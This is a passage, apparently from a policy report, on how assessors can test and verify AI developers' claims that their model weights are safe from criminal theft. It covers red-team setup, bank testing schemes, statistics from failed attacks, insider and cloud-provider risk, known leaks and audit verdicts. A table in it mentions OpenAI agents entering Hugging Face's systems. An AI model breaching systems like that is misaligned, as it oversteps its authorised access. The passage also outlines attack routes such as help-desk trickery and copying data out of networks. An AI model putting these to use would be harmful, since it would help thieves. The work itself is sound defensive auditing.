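The SL3 requirements are much more demanding. The developer's own security team continuously runs penetration tests, concentrating on the software through which people use the weights, and testers also try to enter the buildings. The developer also hires an elite outside red team that can imitate the relevant attackers. RAND suggests people with a record of finding and exploiting weaknesses and experience in groups such as Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown software flaws. The team needs "substantial funding", though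 RAND gives no figure.

The red team also gets help that most gangs would lack. The developer shows it the system's design and code, and gives it employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider. The team can ask for any other access it needs to test other parts of the system. This help makes up for the limited length of the test, since a gang might spend months learning what the team can read in the design documents in a day. But a break-in that relied on the code shows only that a weakness exists, and a gang without the code might never find it. The assessor should therefore record which findings depended on privileged information.

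RAND also wants two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either one fails, RAND counts the system's security as having failed. A developer can therefore fail the test without anyone reaching the weights. This is strict but sensible, because a sound second layer could otherwise hide that the first had stopped working.

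RAND's SL3 list omits deliberate attempts to copy weights out of the system, which RAND includes only at SL4. An assessor checking a claim about criminals should make such attempts anyway, because the developer's claim is that criminals would probably fail to copy the weights.

### Building a team that resembles a criminal group

A red team can be too weak or too strong for the claim. If the ten people in an OC3 group worked for four months, their $1 million budget would allow $25,000 per person per month, including tools and computing. A leading security firm may well charge more than that. In that case the assessor should match the OC3 group's amount of work and skill, and publish the actual price.

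| Setting | For a criminal group at OC3 | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 million, including tools and computing | Letting high fees reduce the attack to a few weeks |
| Time | Several months | Telling the security staff when it starts or ends |
| People | Ten, with experience of networks, cloud systems, deception and buildings | Hiring ten specialists in the same kind of attack |
| Tools | Public and commercial attack tools, and a named AI model with its safeguards off | Using a list of tools from the previous year |
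| Starting access | None in one exercise, an employee's account in another | Combining the two results |
| Forbidden actions | Threats, real bribes, deliberate damage, and opening customers' data or the real weights | Omitting the forbidden routes from the report |
| Goal | Copying a marker file to an outside computer | Protecting the marker better or worse than the weights |

The assessor can scale the same settings down for weaker attackers. An OC2 test needs one capable person for several weeks and up to $10,000, so a developer could pay for 100 of them with the budget of one OC3 test.

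Criminals use some of the actions that testers are forbidden to take. RAND thought that a group at OC3 had a good chance of succeeding with bribery or extortion, but testers cannot threaten an engineer's family. The developer can instead give them access to the engineer's account, as if a threat had worked. The test then shows what a gang could do after a successful threat, but not how likely the engineer would be to give in. If the developer refuses to provide a substitute for a forbidden action, the assessor should list that route as untested.

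The marker file lets the team attempt a theft without putting the real weights at risk. It could contain random numbers, or be a copy of a model whose weights are already public. It should have the same format, storage and access rules as the real weights, because a monitoring system might ignore an unfamiliar kind of file. It also needs to be about as large, because a much smaller file would be unrealistically easy to steal.

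Testers may not need to remove the whole marker to succeed. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might give a thief dangerous abilities, and that weights can be compressed. When setting limits on outgoing data, it recommends assuming that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of the space they occupy. By that rule, testers who copied 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte marker would have succeeded.

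A marker is different from a honeypot, which is bait for intruders. RAND suggests putting fake weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, so that opening them sets off an alarm, although many of its experts doubted that honeypots work. If the red team opens the fake weights, that is a useful test of the developer's alarm, but it doesn't show that the team could steal the real ones.

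### How regulators test banks

The Bank of England and other British financial regulators have used a scheme of realistic attack tests called CBEST since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU. National authorities can adopt it, and financial firms can follow it when EU law requires them to hold such a test. The table draws on the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

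| Question | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scenario? | The regulator names the business services to test, an outside intelligence firm writes the scenarios, and the regulator reviews them | An outside intelligence firm proposes scenarios, and the tested firm selects at least three with advice from the authority's test manager |
| Who attacks? | An accredited company that the tested firm hires | Usually outsiders; the firm's own staff only in exceptional cases |
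| Who knows? | The regulator, the outside companies and a small control group inside the firm | The authority, the outside companies and a small control team inside the firm |
| How long does it take? | About 14 weeks for the testing phase, and nine to 12 months for the whole project | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Who receives the results? | The firm and the regulator | The firm and the authority, which confirms that the test followed the rules |

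Both schemes separate the choice of scenario from the attack. The intelligence firm studies which groups might attack the bank and how, and the testers then imitate those groups. An AI developer could use the same division of labour. The assessor would decide which criminal groups to imitate, and the developer could correct factual errors but could not pick the group that is easiest to defend against.

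Secrecy also matters, because security staff who expect an attack may watch more closely than usual. CBEST participants use a code name for the project and postpone some staff interviews until the attack is over. Secrecy is harder for an assessor who has just spent two months asking an AI developer for settings and logs, since the security team will suspect that an attack is coming. The assessor can reduce the problem by waiting several weeks and keeping the dates from everyone outside the control group.

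A bank that pays for its own test has some incentive to arrange a good result. The Bank of England therefore expects testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has excluded weak systems, warned its security staff or pressured the testers to report a positive outcome. Under TIBER-EU, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test for similar reasons. An AI developer's testers would also need someone to report these suspicions to, such as the lead auditor, and a contract that allows them to do so.

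Testing live systems can cause damage. The control group in a CBEST test can halt it at any time. An AI developer would also want this power if testers came close to disrupting a training run. If the intelligence firm finds a major weakness during its research, the bank can fix it immediately. The testers may then act as if the weakness were still there, so the fix does not spoil the test.

The two schemes also help testers who get stuck, because real attackers may spend months preparing and may break the law. The ECB calls this help a "leg-up", which might be an account, a device or information about a system. The firm should not give the testers the target or turn off a security control for them. An assessor should report every leg-up, because reaching the marker file with three leg-ups is weaker evidence that the defences can be beaten than reaching it unaided.

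Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU is a complete model for testing the security of model weights. The Bank of England says physical attacks may fall outside a CBEST test, but RAND requires tests of physical entry at SL3. TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail, because the ECB wants firms to learn from them. An assessor verifying a public claim has to reach a conclusion, so the assessor and the developer should agree beforehand on what would count against the claim.

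The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Each tactic is one step in an attack, such as obtaining a password, so the total does not show at how many firms the testers reached their target. The testers most often imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

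Many of the weaknesses were basic. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms had poorly adjusted alarms, including those for data leaving the network, or let attackers open outgoing connections from unmonitored devices. Others did not properly separate development systems from those that served customers. All of these could help someone steal model weights. The findings do not show that AI developers have the same problems, but if important financial firms still make these mistakes after a decade of such tests, an assessor should not assume that a much younger company has avoided them.

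### What a failed break-in proves

Suppose a red team tries to steal the marker file and fails. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

With any higher success rate, there would have been a more than 95 per cent chance of at least one theft. The cost column assumes that each attempt uses the full OC3 budget.

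| Failed attempts in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1 million |
| 3 | 63% | $3 million |
| 10 | 26% | $10 million |
| 59 | Just under 5% | $59 million |
| 299 | Just under 1% | $299 million |

After ten failures, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 26 per cent. In the earlier example of a precise claim, a criminal group had at most a 5 per cent chance of theft. To support that figure from the count of attempts alone, an assessor would need 59 consecutive failures, or 93 attempts in total if one succeeded. No developer is likely to pay for 59 operations of several months each. At OC2, however, 59 attempts would cost at most $590,000, so a developer could realistically use this method to support a claim about weaker attackers.

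These figures are too optimistic unless the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Members of one team share training, tools and habits, so they tend to miss the same things. Two security firms may have hired from the same small group of experts, and every team obeys the same list of forbidden actions. If ten attempts consist of two methods tried five times each, and repeating a method always produces the same result, the assessor has only two independent attempts, and the upper limit is 78 per cent instead of 26.

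The defences also change between attempts. If the fourth team gets in and the developer repairs the flaw, the first three teams failed against an older version of the system. Their failures are still some evidence of security, but the assessor cannot simply add them to later ones. Unlike testers, real criminals choose whichever route looks easiest and may try again after a failure.

A single failed attack is still some evidence of strong defences if the team was good. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking weak and strong defences equally likely, and that an excellent team would defeat weak defences 70 per cent of the time and strong ones 5 per cent of the time. If that team fails, the probability that the defences are strong rises from 50 to 76 per cent. If the team could defeat weak defences only 20 per cent of the time, and strong ones still 5 per cent, its failure would raise the probability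 only to 54 per cent. This is a good reason to follow RAND in insisting on an elite team, and to publish the team's experience alongside its result.

Testing the layers separately makes better use of the money. If 29 attempts to defeat one layer all fail, the upper limit on that layer's failure rate is just under 10 per cent. If 29 attempts on the second layer also fail, and the two layers are independent, the chance that an attacker defeats both is at most about 1 per cent. That takes 58 attempts, compared with 299 against the whole system, although the assessor can be only about 90 per cent confident that both limits hold. The calculation is invalid if one administrator's account controls both layers, so the assessor has to check for shared accounts, keys and software first.

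### The route and the time to detection

A pass or fail discards most of what a red team learns. Suppose an assessor received this summary:

> The testers started with no access. They obtained an employee's account on day 9 and entered the research network on day 31. The first alarm sounded on day 33. Security staff closed the account on day 36, before the testers had found the marker file.

The testers failed, but the result is worrying because they were inside for 24 days before anyone noticed and kept their access for another three. A gang that found the weights within two weeks of getting in would have had time to copy out a terabyte at one megabyte per second, unless the transfer itself set off an alarm. A simple count of successes and failures would treat these testers the same as a team that lost its access within an hour of stealing its first password.

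The assessor should therefore record when the testers reached each stage, which control stopped them, when the first alarm sounded, when somebody acted on it, and how much of the marker file left the network. To get the times right, someone in the control group has to see the alarms without telling the security staff that the attack is a test. The ECB requires a TIBER-EU control team to include such a person.

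The developer can also use the route to decide what to repair and retest. In the example, it might make the research network harder to enter and improve the network's alarms. Testers could then start again with the same employee's account, without spending another nine days obtaining it. If security staff shut them out within two hours, that is good evidence the repairs worked against this route, although another team should look for a different route.

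Afterwards, the attackers and defenders should go through the attack together, as they do at the end of a TIBER-EU test. The defenders may find that an early step left a clear trace in a log nobody read, or that it left no trace, which is more serious because a faster response by staff would not have helped.

### Published tests of AI developers

Developers have disclosed much less about attacks on their own defences. Anthropic planned attacks by outside red teams in 2024, but the audits it later reported were reviews of an early design, not attacks on the finished system. Neither OpenAI's embedded evaluations nor AISI's hacking exercises test how well a developer protects its weights.

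Attacks by real criminals also provide some evidence, but the group that failed to get into Anthropic's systems tried for only four days, which is short by OC3 standards.

None of these is a test, with a published design and result, in which outsiders attacked the systems that hold a frontier developer's weights. A developer may have commissioned such a test privately, so an assessor should ask for the full report, including the dates, the attackers' starting access and the actions they were forbidden to take. If the developer will not share the report, the assessor should not count the test as evidence.

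Developers could publish a joint summary, like the one for CBEST, that describes common weaknesses without naming the companies that had them. They would find it harder to stay anonymous than the 13 financial firms did, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and readers might well guess which one had a particular weakness.

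## Insiders, contractors and cloud providers

An outsider who takes over an engineer's account or laptop can do whatever the engineer can. So a developer that cannot stop its own engineers from taking the weights cannot stop a gang that has stolen one engineer's login. A claim of security against non-state attackers therefore means little unless the defences also work against people with access.

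RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's standard excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. That exclusion is hard to apply. Suppose the storage logs show that an engineer's account copied the weights. The logs could look the same whether she acted for herself, a gang stole her login, or a gang bribed her. Anthropic's standard excludes the first case and, on a plain reading, covers the second. The third is unclear, because the gang is in scope and the engineer is not.

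The assessor should therefore test what a privileged account can do, however the developer defines insiders. If one such account can copy out the weights, the developer's claim to be secure against criminal groups is seriously in doubt, because RAND's experts thought these groups had a good chance of bribing or extorting an employee.

### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to other companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement probably breaches the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He wrote when version 2.2 was in force, and his argument has five steps:

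1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.
2. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
3. These companies offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
4. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access. They could alter the entry logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of their choice.
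5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine.

The third step is well supported by Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which lists the cloud services of all three companies among the places where Claude Opus 4.6 runs.

The second step depends on which attackers Anthropic excludes. Habryka thought the cloud companies were not among the ten or so non-state actors that Anthropic leaves out, because this theft would need neither a state's backing nor a new zero-day attack. He also took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors.

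The fifth step is the hardest for outsiders to judge. Habryka cited a paper by Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. He thought most of the measures in the paper were not yet standard in data centres. Another participant replied that standing next to a server does not give anyone access to its data. Amazon's Nitro System, for example, is designed to prevent Amazon's own staff from accessing customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. This is good evidence that someone misusing an administrator's account could not reach the data, but weaker evidence that the data is safe from specialists who attack the hardware itself, since chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

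Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak called even this far too high, because the theft would be a felony and would permanently damage a company such as Microsoft. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over emissions with less to gain. Hodak's objection is persuasive about how likely a theft is, but Anthropic's standard lists kinds of attacker without requiring that they be likely to try.

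Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gave two different answers. He first wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, with no exceptions for clouds, but declined to discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025 dealt with the concern, meaning that Anthropic never promised to stop this attack.

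Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, at first took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, and thought that a definition published by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, supported this. He was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough. Habryka objected that this reading of "insiders" would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies were authorised to access the weights.

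Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, whereas the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". He did not know why it used that wording. He read the policy as placing in scope a partner's employee who can touch the machines but is not authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he said the judgement was not his to make and he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

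Karnofsky also said he would press for clearer wording. The February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without specifying whether a partner's staff could be insiders. RAND also leaves this open, since it gives company employees only as an example of insiders.

Habryka's reading of the text is better, because few people would understand "insider" to include an executive at Amazon. But he has not shown that Anthropic broke its commitment, because nobody has published a test of the fifth step on the machines that run Claude. For a claim about security against criminals, the more likely danger is that a gang bribes a data-centre technician, which would not require an executive to risk prison.

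Four pieces of evidence would go a long way towards settling the dispute:

- a list of the partner roles that Anthropic counts as insiders, with the number of people in each
- proof that the weights stay encrypted on the provider's machines, in memory as well as on disk, and that a machine receives the key only after proving that it runs approved software
- entry and access records that the provider cannot alter without Anthropic noticing
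- the result of a test in which hardware specialists, left alone with a running machine, try to extract a harmless model

The test would be the most direct evidence. If the specialists succeeded, Anthropic would have to improve the protection or state openly that its claim does not cover technicians.

### Known leaks and intrusions

No criminals are publicly known to have stolen weights from a frontier developer's protected servers, but people have obtained weights, research secrets and access to restricted models in other ways.

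| Case | Who was responsible | What they obtained | Did a claim about theft cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | A hacker, whom the company believed to be a private individual | Details of AI designs from staff discussions | No; it predates the claims, which concern weights |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Unidentified | Weights | No; it predates the claims |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | Weights, in compressed form | No; it predates the claims |
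| Anthropic's website, March 2026 | Security researchers | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | No; the files were not weights |
| Mercor, an AI industry supplier, 2026 | The hacking group Lapsus$ | Allegedly about 4 terabytes of data | No; the data belonged to a supplier |
| Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026 | A private online group that included a contractor's employee | Use of the model | No; nobody is known to have taken weights |
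| Anthropic API key, disclosed in August 2026 | Contractors at data-labelling firms | Use of several models | No; they took no weights |
| An AI vendor, 2026 | The Russian-speaking group GTG-50020 | Keys to several companies' models | Not directly; the group wanted to use an unreleased Claude model, not to copy it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents from OpenAI | Entry to the company's systems | No; the target was not one of the developers making the claims |

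Both weight leaks that RAND cited involved copies the developer had shared. Meta had let approved researchers download LLaMA before somebody posted it online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed his company's leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak is known to have required a break-in at the developer, so better defences around the developers' own servers would probably not have prevented them.

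The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI messaging system more than a year earlier. OpenAI told its staff and board at the time, but not the public. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, which is a modest point in favour of its defences. However, messages can contain passwords and descriptions of the network, which would help with a later attack.

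The Mythos Preview case shows how a supplier's weakness can help outsiders reach a restricted model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to Tom's Hardware, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew about from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Lapsus$ had broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group, TeamPCP, had compromised. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment.

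Anthropic's August report may describe the same incident, since it also concerns contractors and Mythos Preview in April. But in that account the contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key, rather than guessing a location. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether these were one incident or two.

The contractors' key gave them Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology, according to another article in The Next Web. The harm could therefore resemble that of a theft for as long as they had access, though Anthropic could cut that access off. Mowshowitz thought biological misuse unlikely and was far more worried that someone had used the key for distillation, which would have copied some of the model's abilities without taking its weights.

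### Why the absence of a known theft is weak evidence

A developer's weights may have been stolen even if no theft is known, because copying is easy to miss and the thief may have no reason to reveal it. A hacktivist would probably publish the weights, so a developer can reasonably cite the lack of any known theft as evidence that no hacktivist has them. The same fact is much weaker evidence against theft by a gang looking for a buyer, a terrorist group or a rival company, all of which would benefit from secrecy.

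Developers also miss incidents that are easier to detect than a careful theft. Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. After finding the long gap in its biology classifiers, the company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. Even if a developer finds a theft, the law may not require a report, as in California when nobody was hurt.

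A year with no known theft is weak evidence that a developer's defences are strong, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an assessor considers weak and strong defences equally likely. Suppose also that each year somebody steals the weights from 30 per cent of developers with weak defences and 3 per cent of those with strong ones, and that a quarter of thefts become known within the year. A year with no known theft would raise the probability that the defences are strong from 50 to only 52 per cent. If every theft became known within the year, the probability would rise to 58 per cent. In the earlier example, one failed attack by an excellent red team raised it to 76 per cent.

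The calculation also assumes that someone tried to steal from the developer. If no capable group attacked it that year, the absence of a theft is not evidence that its defences work. A developer that wants credit for its record should show the assessor which attacks it detected, how far each one got and what stopped it.

### Checking partners and suppliers

The assessor should first list every outside organisation that holds a copy of the weights, and separately list those that can only use the models. The first list should include cloud providers and, as the Mistral leak shows, any customer or tester that runs the model on its own machines. It should also include the companies that repair these organisations' hardware, store their backups and destroy their old disks. A data-labelling firm belongs on the second list, because its staff can misuse a model but have no access to its weights.

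For each holder, the developer should say who monitors the copy. Anthropic, for example, said in February 2026 that it did not monitor the use of its models on the two classified government clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. An assessor without a clearance may be unable to inspect those systems, and should then name them as excluded from the verdict.

The contracts show what the developer can require of each partner. The assessor should look for:

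- a right to inspect the machines, including at short notice
- a deadline for reporting a suspected break-in
- limits on who may enter the rooms or service the hardware
- rules for vetting staff and using subcontractors
- a duty to delete old copies and prove it

If the developer has no right to inspect a cloud partner's security, it can only repeat the partner's own claims about it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so the assessor should ask for that document for each cloud.

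Where a contract leaves vetting to a vendor, an assessor should take a sample of contractors and check what the vendor did before hiring each one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic left the vetting of people on its feedback platforms to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less skilled weapon makers whom the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

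Partners should supply the same evidence as the developer: live settings, access logs and the results of attacks. The developer's own controls may not cover a partner's staff. Anthropic's rules about approved software and devices, for example, do little to stop an Amazon technician from physically tampering with a server. The assessor needs to find the control that does, and see evidence that it works on the machines running Claude. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the assessor should exclude the provider's copies of the model from any favourable verdict.

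### Testing insiders and counting access

A red team can imitate several kinds of insider by starting with the accounts or physical access each would have. The assessor should report the results for each kind separately, because Anthropic treats them differently in its claim.

| Starting position | What to find out | Covered by Anthropic's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process weights | Whether she can gain access through a shared tool or a careless approval | Yes |
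| An engineer who can request access and acts for herself | How much she can remove before anyone stops her | No |
| Criminals who control the same engineer's account | Whether they can also get the second person's approval | Yes, on a plain reading |
| A technician at a cloud provider | Whether physical access is enough to read the weights | Disputed |
| A contractor at a data-labelling firm | Whether the account can reach other models, or any system that stores weights | Unclear for stealing weights; no for unauthorised use |

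The second and third tests may use the same account. If the team uses that account to remove the marker file, the developer should not be able to dismiss the result by calling the attacker an insider. The defence against both kinds of attack is to ensure that no single account can take the weights, even if its owner is dishonest.

The assessor should also compare the number of people who can reach the weights with the number who need to. Suppose each person has an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of being bribed, threatened or tricked into giving up an account. The yearly chance of at least one such case is about 10 per cent with 100 people and about 86 per cent with 2,000. These figures are illustrative, and a thief would still have to get past the other controls, but the difference between them shows why Habryka and Karnofsky's disagreement about numbers matters.

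An assessor can use access records to make a first estimate of how many people need access to the weights. If 200 people could open the weights over the past 90 days and only 35 did, the developer should explain why the other 165 keep their access. Some may be on call for emergencies, but the developer could give them temporary access when one occurs. Some of the 35 may not need access either, if they could do the same work through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. The assessor should repeat the count at each partner and include everyone who can physically reach the machines, even those not authorised to read the weights.

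## Reaching a verdict and setting its expiry

By the end of the tests, the assessor has a list of copies of the weights, months of logs, a red team's timeline and probably a few refusals. The assessor must then turn these into an opinion that people outside the company can use. Accountants have detailed rules for this step, and the assessor can borrow many of them.

### Four verdicts

Verifiers need verdicts for claims about theft similar to those auditors use for company accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for firms that audit listed companies, and its *AS 3105* describes three alternatives to a clean opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

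| Verdict | Evidence needed | Closest accounting term |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A checked list of every copy; records showing that the controls worked throughout the period; a failed attack by a team as strong as the attacker in the claim | Unqualified opinion |
| Supported with stated exceptions | The same evidence for most systems, and a weakness or gap that the assessor can confine to particular systems, attackers or dates | Qualified opinion |
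| Not supported | A successful theft by the testers, or a route that the attacker in the claim could use; alternatively, full access that still yields too little evidence for so strong a claim | Adverse opinion |
| Not testable with the access given | Gaps large enough to change the verdict, with a list of what the assessor requested and who refused | Disclaimer |

A verdict of "not supported" can mean that the defences fall short of the claim or that there is too little evidence to tell whether they meet it, and the assessor should state which. A developer that claims a 1 per cent chance of theft may have excellent defences and still be unable to support that figure.

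A developer that expects a bad result may refuse access because it prefers "not testable" to "not supported". Accounting rules limit what a client can gain this way. The PCAOB says an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts the work, so the client can't hide its worst records and still get a favourable verdict on the rest. *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers claims outside company accounts. If an assessor lacks some evidence but knows of a serious misstatement, it requires them to report both the gap and the misstatement. Under that rule, testers who stole the marker file from one cluster would report the theft even if the developer had refused them access to another.

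The IAASB also requires assessors to state the conclusion directly after thorough work, but after lighter work to write only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim was wrong. That can sound reassuring, but an assessor who had examined very little could truthfully write it. An AAL-1 audit would justify only the weaker wording.

### An invented case

Larkmoor, an invented AI developer, claims that organised criminals would probably fail to copy its best model's weights from any system that holds them. Before the tests, Larkmoor and the assessor agree to assume that the criminals have ten professionals, $1 million and no existing access. They also agree that "probably fail" means at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and that the testers succeed if they remove a tenth of the marker file.

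The assessor finds 43 copies of the weights, 31 on Larkmoor's own machines and 12 with three cloud partners. Partners A and B allow inspection, but partner C, which holds four copies, refuses. For the other 39 copies, every read during a 180-day period matches an approved person or program.

Ten testers then attack for four months, using the best AI model available with its safeguards off. They trick the help desk into resetting an employee's password and enter a research system, where they stay for eight days before security staff notice and remove them. They never reach the marker file. Larkmoor adds alarms to the research system, but the assessment ends before anyone can test them.

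The assessor writes:

> In our opinion, Larkmoor's defences on 30 June 2027 would probably have stopped an organised criminal group from copying the weights held by Larkmoor and by partners A and B. The exception is a research system in which such a group might have spent at least eight days unnoticed. Larkmoor has since added alarms to that system, but we have not tested them. Partner C holds four complete copies of the weights but refused us access to its systems, so we express no opinion on whether a criminal group could take those copies. Because a thief needs only one copy, we have not verified Larkmoor's claim that its weights are secure on every system that holds them. This opinion expires on 31 January 2028, or earlier if any event listed in the annex occurs.

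"Probably" has the meaning agreed before the tests. One failed attack is weak evidence that the chance of theft is below 20 per cent, so the assessor also relies heavily on the access records. Another competent assessor might weigh the same evidence differently, which is why the opinion begins "In our opinion".

The research system is an exception because Larkmoor passed the agreed test with one of its defences not working. If the testers had found a way from there to the weights, they could have removed about 0.7 terabytes in eight days at one megabyte per second. The new alarms may solve this, but the assessor can't give Larkmoor credit for them until someone has tested them. If the old alarms were part of one of the two independent layers that RAND wants at SL3, the assessor may also have to report that Larkmoor missed that benchmark.

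Partner C's refusal is harder to handle. The PCAOB gives model wording for an auditor who could not examine a company's investment in a foreign affiliate. The auditor approves the accounts "except for" any corrections the missing evidence might have required. This works because the investment is one item among many, and the other figures are still useful. But a thief who steals one copy of the weights has the whole model. "Supported, except for partner C" would suggest that the gap affects only 4 of the 43 copies, when it could defeat the entire claim. The assessor therefore gives a favourable opinion only on the inspected systems and states that the wider claim is unverified. The IAASB allows separate conclusions on different parts of a claim.

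The PCAOB also wants the exception to describe the possible effect of the missing evidence, not just the restriction. The Larkmoor opinion therefore mentions four copies that criminals might be able to take, because readers could not tell from "we could not inspect partner C" alone why the refusal mattered. The PCAOB also rejects "subject to" as a substitute for "except for" because it is too weak.

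Small changes to the facts would change the verdict. If Larkmoor itself had withheld the logs for its main cluster, its claim would be "not testable". If the testers had copied a tenth of the marker file, the claim would be "not supported", however good the access records were.

### Arguing from controls to an outcome

The assessor needs to show how the findings lead to the opinion. Engineers in other fields do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains the method. Whoever writes the case divides the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, monitoring report or other evidence to support it. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO 21434, already requires such arguments.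 In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues used a similar structure to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat each smaller claim, which specialists call "defeaters". Larkmoor's case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor knows where every usable copy is | Its own list and the assessor's separate search | Partner C has made a backup that nobody listed | Open |
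| Only approved people and programs can read a copy | 180 days of reads matched to approvals | Approvers accept every request without checking | Answered: they refused 31 of 400 requests |
| Staff would notice an intruder in time | Test alarms and the red team's timeline | An intruder can stay unnoticed for days | Confirmed in one research system |
| A thief could not remove a usable copy quickly | Test transfers on every known route | An unlisted route has no limit | Partly answered |
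| The testers were as capable as the criminals | Their experience, hours and tools | Criminals now have better tools | Answered for June 2027 only |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats an open doubt as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument. The claim may still be true. How much a doubt matters depends on which part of the argument it affects. The slow detection in Larkmoor's research system matters less while access control keeps intruders away from the weights. An unlisted backup at partner C could defeat the whole case, because Larkmoor's controls might not protect a copy it doesn't know about.

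Developers easily overlook weaknesses in their own arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends having outside challengers look for flaws. It suggests prioritising doubts by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. At Larkmoor, the doubt about partner C would rank near the top because it is very damaging and one inspection could resolve it.

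The Frontier Model Forum lists several errors a challenger should look for. A developer might treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignore findings that contradict its claim, or rely on an assumption nobody has checked. It might also be too confident about attackers' limits and overlook a simple trick, such as the call to Larkmoor's help desk.

An assessor cannot calculate the probability of theft from a list of controls, even knowing how likely each one is to work. Suppose each of RAND's 262 controls had an independent 99 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them worked would be only about 7 per cent, but this would not mean a 93 per cent chance of theft. Many failures would give a thief nothing useful, while one failure on the right server might be enough. The assessor would also need to know which combinations of failures open a route for a thief, how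 often those failures occur together, and how likely criminals are to find them.

Calculating confidence in the argument is difficult too. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. If the components were independent, 95 per cent confidence in each would give only about 70 per cent confidence in the overall claim. To be 95 per cent confident overall, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures, though several different arguments for the same claim might help.

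The assessor should also distinguish the probability stated in a claim from their confidence that the claim is true. Larkmoor claims that criminals have at most a 20 per cent chance of success. The assessor might be 80 per cent confident that this is true, but that does not mean the chance of theft is 20 per cent. A developer can often increase the assessor's confidence by making a weaker claim.

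### How verdicts go wrong

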